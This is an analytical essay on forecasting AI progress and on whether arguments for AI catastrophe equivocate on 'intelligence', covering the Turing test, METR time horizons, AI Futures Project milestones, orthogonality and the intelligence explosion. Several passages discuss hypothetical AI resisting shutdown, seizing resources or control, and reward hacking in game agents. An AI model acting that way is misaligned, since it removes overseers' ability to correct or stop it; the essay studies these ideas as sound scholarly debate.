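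The method is easy to misuse. Replacing "intelligent" with "smart" changes nothing. Muehlhauser's own substitute, "efficient cross-domain optimization", clarifies his meaning but gives no practical way to tell whether a machine has reached some level of it by 2035. A forecaster needs a substitute that describes something people could recognize when they saw it, even if they disagree about intelligence.

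### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

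Turing's forecast was right about storage but wrong about conversation. He counted storage in binary digits, so 10⁹ is 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer's disk held far more than that in 2000. At a contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges identified the programs correctly about nine times in ten after five minutes. In 2014, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced ten of thirty judges in London that it was human. The organizers announced that it had passed, since 33 percent is more than the 30 percent in Turing's forecast, but critics replied that a foreign child has an excuse for odd answers.

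*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the clearest success. Participants talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73 percent of the time, so they identified it correctly only 27 percent of the time. That is well below Turing's 70 percent, so his forecast came true about 25 years late. The baseline systems did much worse. Participants took GPT-4o for the human 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so Turing's game is a poor guide to what else a system can do.

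Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely and got the opposite result. Only one participant misidentified the language model, GPT-4. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why other researchers found that machines passed. The result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 could pass for human under long questioning, but it hardly counts against Turing's forecast, which specified five minutes. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in a harder version of the test, with no restrictions on the questions.

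Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That forecast was about how people would use the word "thinking", and they still disagree about whether it applies to machines.

### What a machine outdoes and what it changes

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition does not depend on what intelligence is. Because Good wrote "all", nobody has to decide how much each activity counts, and a machine that outdid every mathematician but could not reliably count coffee mugs would not qualify. The definition also avoids the phrase "human level". Harris and Yudkowsky both call AI that exactly matches humans at every task a mirage, since a machine that can do everything else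 will also do arithmetic as well as a calculator, and so better than any human.

Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better machines. We can tell that his date was wrong without a theory of intelligence. But his definition sets an extremely high threshold, and AI might change the world long before it surpassed everyone at everything.

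In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of specialized programs could qualify, even if nobody would call any of them AGI. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

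Historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began, so people may argue about when transformative AI arrived, but they are unlikely to argue about whether it did. But they could confirm its arrival only after its effects had spread, and governments and companies that want to prepare need something they can measure earlier.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed such a measure in March 2025. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve of the form

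chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. If β is 0.6, a model with a horizon of one hour will succeed at about 80 percent of tasks that take a person 12 minutes and about 20 percent of tasks that take five hours.

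A forecast that uses a measure like this can be shown to be wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon on its software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only estimated how long a person would take.

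In November METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, horizons will grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) by November 2027. The 27-hour result is close to Cotra's January guess, but because the tasks have changed, it doesn't settle whether she was right. Her forecast would have been easier to judge if she had also specified what to do when METR replaced its tasks.

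The trend in METR's time horizons seems to be more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis on LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, that shifts a forecast by only about four months. The trend itself could be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, because those tasks would then be harder than their times suggest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

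The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early part of the trend without knowing this could have underestimated how hard later progress would be.

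### Replacing the best researchers

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group used to forecast when this would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

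They now prefer to extend the trend in "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles. If engineers go from 1.5 times their normal speed to twice that speed, the gain has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and another doubling would bring them to three times their normal speed. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about, but much of the evidence for it comes from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

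*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts, and all of them now expect this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

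The main reason for the change was a single estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

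They then made the forecast in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the middle result was February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but several of the methods rely on the same estimate, so an error in it would affect all of those methods. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

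These are serious reasons for doubt, and none of them depends on the meaning of "intelligence". Lanier could accept that a company would rather keep its AI than its staff and still say no machine is intelligent. Someone who thinks AI is already intelligent could doubt that the company will make that choice in 2027.

The group's next milestone is less precisely defined. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at "virtually all tasks" before 2028. People could easily disagree about how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

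### Could the machines carry on without us?

Cotra dislikes phrases like "virtually all" because people interpret them very differently. In a January 2026 essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she proposes forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supplies and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

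For her forecast to come true, Cotra says, AI systems would have to run robots that maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and the wafers into chips, and put up buildings to hold them. They would have to find substitutes as materials ran short, and eventually make scientific discoveries that no human had made. Cotra expects that many people who say AGI is already here would call her forecast crazy. She sees this as an advantage, because it shows that she and they disagree about the future and not just about a term.

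Her milestone is also closely connected to the danger that most concerns her. A hostile AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would soon shut down. But Cotra adds that AI might take control of the world while people still did the physical work, so people could be in danger even without a self-sufficient AI population.

The meaning of the milestone is clear, but nobody could test for it directly. Observers could only study which jobs people still do in mines, chip factories and power stations, and judge whether machines could take them over in time. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of this work and nobody is sure how much the robots need the few remaining human workers.

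### Predicting the win but not the moves

Cotra does not say how the machines would replace a scarce material, and Lifland and colleagues do not say what their automated researcher would discover. They predict a result without predicting the steps, as people did when they expected AlphaGo to win but could not predict its moves. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that commentators thought it might be a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

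Game players have a formula for forecasts of this kind. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula doesn't require knowledge of any moves, but it does require the players' ratings, which come from earlier games against opponents of known strength. Before the match with Lee, AlphaGo's public record as a serious competitor consisted mainly of five wins against Fan Hui, a much weaker professional, and AlphaGo had improved in the five months since. That is why Yudkowsky and many Go experts could misjudge it. A superintelligence would have no rating to put into the formula.

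The setting also has to stay much the same. Lee could not change the rules of Go mid-game or switch AlphaGo off, but people losing to a machine outside a board game might try to do both.

Finally, the forecaster has to know the system's goal, as everybody did with AlphaGo. An automated researcher's goal is fairly easy to know, because its employer sets it problems and can see whether it solves them. But Yudkowsky thinks developers will find it technically difficult to give a more powerful AI a particular goal and make it keep it, so he looks for predictions that hold whatever the goal is. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, and so does a machine with almost any other goal.

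### A test from the philosophy of vagueness

Philosophers deal with vague words in a similar way, by looking for statements that are true wherever one draws the line. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a man of six foot six is tall on any reasonable reading, while a man of five foot ten is tall only on some. Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper, a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

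This suggests that a forecast is unaffected by a dispute over a word if it holds on every reasonable reading of that word. The table applies three readings of AGI to two claims about what will be true once AGI exists. On the first reading, AGI is a system that does as well as experts on exam questions in many subjects. On the second, it is a system that can match people at virtually every mental task. On the third, which is based on OpenAI's charter, AGI exists when machines are outperforming people at most economically valuable work in the actual economy.

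| Reading of AGI | AI outdoes most people at some skilled work | Machines do most paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam results | True, since most people cannot solve technical problems as well as experts | Could be false, since passing exams is not the same as doing jobs |
| Matches people at virtually every mental task | True, since matching a good programmer already means outdoing most people | Could be false, since many jobs are physical and the system might be too expensive to use widely |
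| Outperforms people at most valuable work, in the actual economy | True, since most of the work includes some skilled work | True or very nearly so |

The claim about skilled work can be stated without the word "intelligence." It is modest and already true of current systems. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimization tasks.

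The claim about paid work fails this test. It could still be true, but people who make it have to say which AGI they mean. The same applies to forecasts of dates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster sees a 99 percent chance of AGI by 2030 in the exam sense, a 50 percent chance in the mental-task sense and a 10 percent chance in the economic sense. If the forecaster just says "AGI by 2030", a listener can't tell whether the forecaster thinks it is nearly certain or quite unlikely.

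The test also helps explain why people struggle to agree on when AGI arrives. Suppose systems first satisfied the three readings in 2025, 2029 and 2045. "AGI will exist by 2050" would be true on all three readings, but "AGI will arrive in 2029" would be true on only one. "There is some year in which AGI first arrives" would also be true on all three, even though no single year would be right on all of them. Some philosophers think this last result counts against supervaluationism. For forecasters, it is a reason to prefer a late deadline to an exact year.

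The test depends on which readings count as reasonable, and people can disagree about that too. Someone who uses AGI to mean a machine with conscious experiences could reject even the modest claim, because a conscious machine might be bad at every kind of skilled work. A forecast also passes the test more easily if it predicts very little. A forecast that AI will still exist in 2030 is safe on any reading, but it wouldn't help someone choose a career.

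### Capability does not settle impact

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if we knew precisely what a system could do, we would know little about its effects. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they distinguish capability, which belongs to an AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. In the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, they count proving unsolved theorems as a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments as powers that somebody has to grant.

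Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same distinction to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the economy as well as the system, so laboratory tests of the system couldn't establish it. For example, an AI could not do everything a medical researcher does unless people let it run large experiments on human subjects, and they think people shouldn't and won't. They also point out that people move to other tasks when machines take over their old ones, so the work that counts as valuable keeps changing.

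Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments had to write new laws. They expect the same of AI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious as soon as it exploded and whose effects were immediate. In their view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not give anyone a reason to act differently.

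This is a strong objection to any forecast that infers an effect directly from an ability. The date of an effect is the date of the ability plus however long people take to use it. Two people might agree that AI will be able to do most office work by 2028, but if one expects businesses to take three years to adopt it and the other expects thirty, they will disagree by 27 years about when most office jobs disappear. They would need evidence about how quickly businesses adopt AI to resolve this, because they would still disagree if they stated their forecasts without the word "intelligence".

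Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a much weaker objection to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It doesn't affect METR's trend, and it applies only partly to Cotra's milestone, because she includes adoption in the definition. An AI that could run a power station does not make a population self-sufficient if humans still run all the power stations.

In reply to the argument about slow adoption, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles will delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and if their suppliers are slow to automate, they can enter the suppliers' business. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives to discourage companies from using AI without enough human oversight. The disagreement is therefore largely about how companies will behave, which can't be settled by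 testing AI systems.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some support to Cotra. If the assessment is right, AI has already had a large effect inside one company, long before the rest of the economy has reorganized around it. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed that AI might speed up its own development without limit, and they recommended setting up early warnings for this, though they expected costs, limited computing power and slow data collection to hinder that acceleration.

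Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, because progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed without running into them. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow research later. He substantially revised his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately revised his estimate of whether runaway progress will follow.

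Other evidence suggests that success on benchmarks carries over poorly to ordinary work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs and that AI does worse on messy tasks. METR's November evaluation included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. The same month, Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

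Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data published by OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can handle in their own daily work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, Naam calculates that the horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's general index instead of using direct measurements. Critics have also objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

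Even if the ratios are right, their implications depend on how fast the horizons are growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's rate. If horizons on real work are growing as fast as those on benchmarks, real work is only 18 months behind. Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. That would be a serious problem for forecasts of job automation based on benchmarks, but a few months of data from one company are not enough to be sure.

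Even the forecasts of capability depend partly on what people do. In their forecast for 2027, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development, and then they urge the whole industry to pause. If companies took their advice and no automated researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not be wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

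## Do arguments for AI catastrophe shift between meanings of intelligence?

A forecaster can often make a single prediction without the word "intelligence". Avoiding the word is harder in an argument that links several claims, and a vague word can do more harm there because its meaning can shift between claims. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. For example, someone might argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Both premises are true if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, but the conclusion is false because crows have black feathers. If the case for AI catastrophe equivocates on "intelligence", its conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true.

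### Two premises and two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring this charge against what they take to be the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An AI with any level of intelligence could have any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

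They call the opening premise the singularity claim. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and uses the Earth and everyone on it as raw material.

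Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. In the singularity claim, they read it as general intelligence, which humans have and a superintelligence has much more of. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon read it as instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. They then look for a single meaning that makes both premises true.

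If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, a machine that outdid people in virtually all domains would also outdo them at ethics. A person brought up to believe that life's purpose is to count grains of sand could come to question this, so presumably a superintelligence could question its own goals. Defending the orthogonality thesis would then require claiming that the machine could not reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them and ignore the result. Yet people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

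Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo was superhuman at reaching its goal and threatened nobody, because it had no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a more dangerous chess computer, which works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power, a secure power supply and nobody able to turn it off. But to work that out, the computer has to consider its situation outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think like the general would never question whether winning at chess is worth so much.

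They say that, on the standard picture, an enormously improved AlphaGo could realize that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary and conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence. They accept that powerful instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

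### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether paperclips matter, since it could think about anything that people can. But he argues that it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to a goal such as preserving ecosystems would usually not lead to more paperclips, so it would keep its current goal.

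This also explains why the line is not arbitrary. The general who gives up a battle still aims to win the war, and the chess computer that secures its electricity still aims to win at chess, so both have reconsidered only the means to their final goal.

A paperclip maximizer might even give up its goal of maximizing paperclips if doing so would lead to more of them. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures it and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The machine accepts because that way there will be more paperclips.

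Evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not simply see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

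He also admits an exception. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and no such agent can know them without acting on them, then a superintelligence would abandon its goal of making paperclips unless morality favored that goal. Häggström calls this combination of assumptions the Moral Realism Tall Order and is skeptical of it. Even if it held, it might not save us, because if morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine might take human brains apart and rearrange the matter to produce more pleasure.

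In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung doubts that even these assumptions would make a superintelligence behave well. He cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths, and 41 percent toward moral internalism. On a strong version of internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Internalists can still accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave ethically, because they would say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong while turning people into paperclips, internalists would likewise conclude that it didn't really mean what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting."

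### The argument with one meaning throughout

Intelligence can be defined as skill at reaching goals in a wide range of environments, which is roughly how Legg and Hutter summarize the seventy definitions they collected. Under this definition, the argument for catastrophe is that people may build machines with far more of this skill than they have themselves, that such skill could go with almost any final goal, and that some of those goals would be fatal to us. The argument uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. Requiring a wide range of environments excludes AlphaGo, which only plays Go, but includes a machine that can detect its own off switch, whether or not that machine cares about ethics.

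Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom gives two definitions of intelligence and that a superhuman Go program is not enough for a catastrophe. Their objection fails because an agent can reconsider its means without giving up its ends. It still leaves the factual question of whether broad ability tends to lead to good values.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are inseparable in anything that evolved, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals but less reassuring about machines, which may have quite different needs. Values tied to an organism's needs can also be harmful to others, since many animals flourish by eating other animals. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests more hopefully that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to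 moral considerations may depend on each other, so that a machine with no sense of morality would also be worse at solving problems.

Dung finds some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, a method in which developers reward a system for certain behavior. They can choose almost any reward, and the system becomes good at collecting it. Some game-playing programs have learned to score points by going in circles forever instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a machine to handle a wide range of complex real tasks with such a pointless reward. He says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. Researchers could look for such a link without agreeing on what intelligence is.

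The orthogonality thesis claims less than people often suppose. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states it as a claim about which agents can exist. To make it plausible, he imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, even though we don't care about paperclips for their own sake.

But something possible can still be very unlikely. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that advocates of work on AI risk sometimes defend the claim that bad goals are possible, then argue as if they had shown that bad goals are likely. This is also equivocation, and changing the definition of intelligence would not remove it. Häggström avoids it by claiming only that the two premises establish a risk above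 zero. His own estimate of around 10 percent in the next hundred years rests on much longer arguments in a book.

### The intelligence explosion without intelligence

The singularity claim also needs support, which usually comes from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing better machines. This argument is about growth, so it seems to require a quantity that grows.

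In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examines the argument as a progression from AI at about the level of an average human, to AI more intelligent than any human, to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The later steps depend on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

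He concedes that this depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another. Suppose that four machines, each designed by the one before, score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. On this scale, each machine is ten times as intelligent as its designer, and the proportionality thesis appears to hold. If we instead use the base-10 logarithm of those scores, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are now 100, 50 and 33 percent, which looks like diminishing returns.

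Chalmers therefore restates the argument without intelligence. Take any capacity that systems can have to different degrees, such as programming ability, and call its amount *G*. For a system *x*, let *G*′(*x*) be the largest amount of the capacity that *x* could give to a system it creates. He needs two assumptions about it:

- *G*′(us) > *G*(us), so people can build a system with more of the capacity than they have.
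- Among the systems that follow, if *a* has more of the capacity than *b*, then *G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

If the first machine has δ times as much of the capacity as we do, and each machine builds the best successor it can, then the *n*th machine has at least δⁿ times as much. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 percent per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

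People may not care about programming ability for its own sake, so Chalmers adds a capacity they do care about, *H*, such as the ability to do science. *H* doesn't have to grow in proportion to *G*, but a large enough increase in *G* must always be able to produce some increase in *H*. He finds this more plausible for doing science than for being happy. The final condition is that nothing stops the process. A war or a shortage of resources could stop it, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will not want to continue, or will prevent others from continuing.

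This is a good answer to the objection that the argument collapses without a definition of intelligence. But scales remain a problem, because the assumption about *G*′ compares ratios, and "twice as good at programming" is no clearer than "twice as intelligent". A quantity with natural units, such as the amount of research a laboratory does in a year, would work better. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is about the right kind of measurement, but it covers only one step, and Chalmers's argument requires dozens.

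The argument depends on the assumption that gains stay proportional. If each generation instead improves by half as much as the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on), the machines never get more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point.

### Does the growth continue?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and disputes the assumptions about growth. He first distinguishes relative from absolute growth. Going from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Constant relative growth is exponential, but it need not be fast. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Many accounts of the intelligence explosion assume that the relative growth rate itself keeps rising, so that intelligence approaches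 infinity in a finite time, which is 18 months in one of Bostrom's models.

Such curves have misled people before. A 1960 model based on the accelerating growth of the world's population implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but the actual number is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept the doublings going by spending vastly more. Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process gets only ten times faster.

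He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings.

The chess example supports Thorstad less than it seems to, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Against a given opponent, every extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. A program that gains 400 rating points each decade is therefore improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by that ratio, and neither is the true rate. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that keeps rising exponentially. METR's time horizons, introduced the following year, fit that description,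 though Fithian's analysis suggests that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty.

The choice of scale matters to forecasters. Suppose one AI system answers 30 of the 100 questions on a programming test, and its successor answers 60. With the older system, engineers take 100 days to produce a new chip, spending 20 days on programming and 80 waiting for the factory. If the successor halves the programming time, the chip takes 90 days. The score has doubled, but the engineers produce chips only about 11 percent faster, and even instant programming would save them just 10 more days. The doubling also depends on which questions the test includes. If it had included another 100 questions that both systems could easily answer, the scores would have been 130 and 160, a rise of 23 percent.

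Effects can also grow faster than scores. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish the job 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 37 percent of the time, so a one-point gain in its score means it finishes the job nearly three times as often.

Thorstad does identify a real shift of meaning in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in their design ability was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that the thesis is about intelligence, while the example is about design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was, yet could not have designed a computer. The example also comes from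 the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about whether gains would stay proportional after many rounds of improvement. The objection about meaning doesn't defeat the version with *G*, but that version loses much of its evidence.

A catastrophe might not require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad acknowledges newer arguments that don't assume one, but replies that their proponents must then explain how less extraordinary machines could overpower humanity, since people would have more time to notice and react.

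### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares use a single account of intelligence throughout *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they explain it in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They compare it to defining an engine as something that turns other forms of energy into motion. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel all do this, though they have little in common inside. Similarly, they define an intelligence as anything that predicts what it will observe and steers toward particular outcomes. For example, the stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate.

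They argue that predictions have an objective score. Suppose a system assigns an 80 percent chance to the sky being blue and a 20 percent chance to it being gray. If its trainers reward it with the probability it gave to the correct answer, it will learn to exaggerate, because claiming to be certain of blue scores 0.8 on average, while reporting its real estimate scores only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the trainers use the logarithm of that probability instead, it scores best by reporting its real estimate. The average score is about −0.50 for an honest 80 percent and about −0.93 for a claim of 99 percent. The logarithm also gives the same total whether the trainers ask about the sky's color and the wetness of the ground separately or as one combined question. Since there is only one reality to check against, minds with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better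 at prediction.

Steering doesn't tend to produce agreement in this way, because success depends on the destination. Two brilliant generals may be fighting each other. Similarly, if Alice loves pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob.

This makes the orthogonality thesis easy to state. A machine can get better at predicting and steering without coming to steer where people would like. The thesis also no longer requires the machine to be confused about anything. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a bird whose species feels strongly that the correct number of stones in a nest is prime. She explains that aliens who steer toward something else don't disagree with her about whether thirteen is correct. Such aliens could accurately predict which nests the birds would admire.

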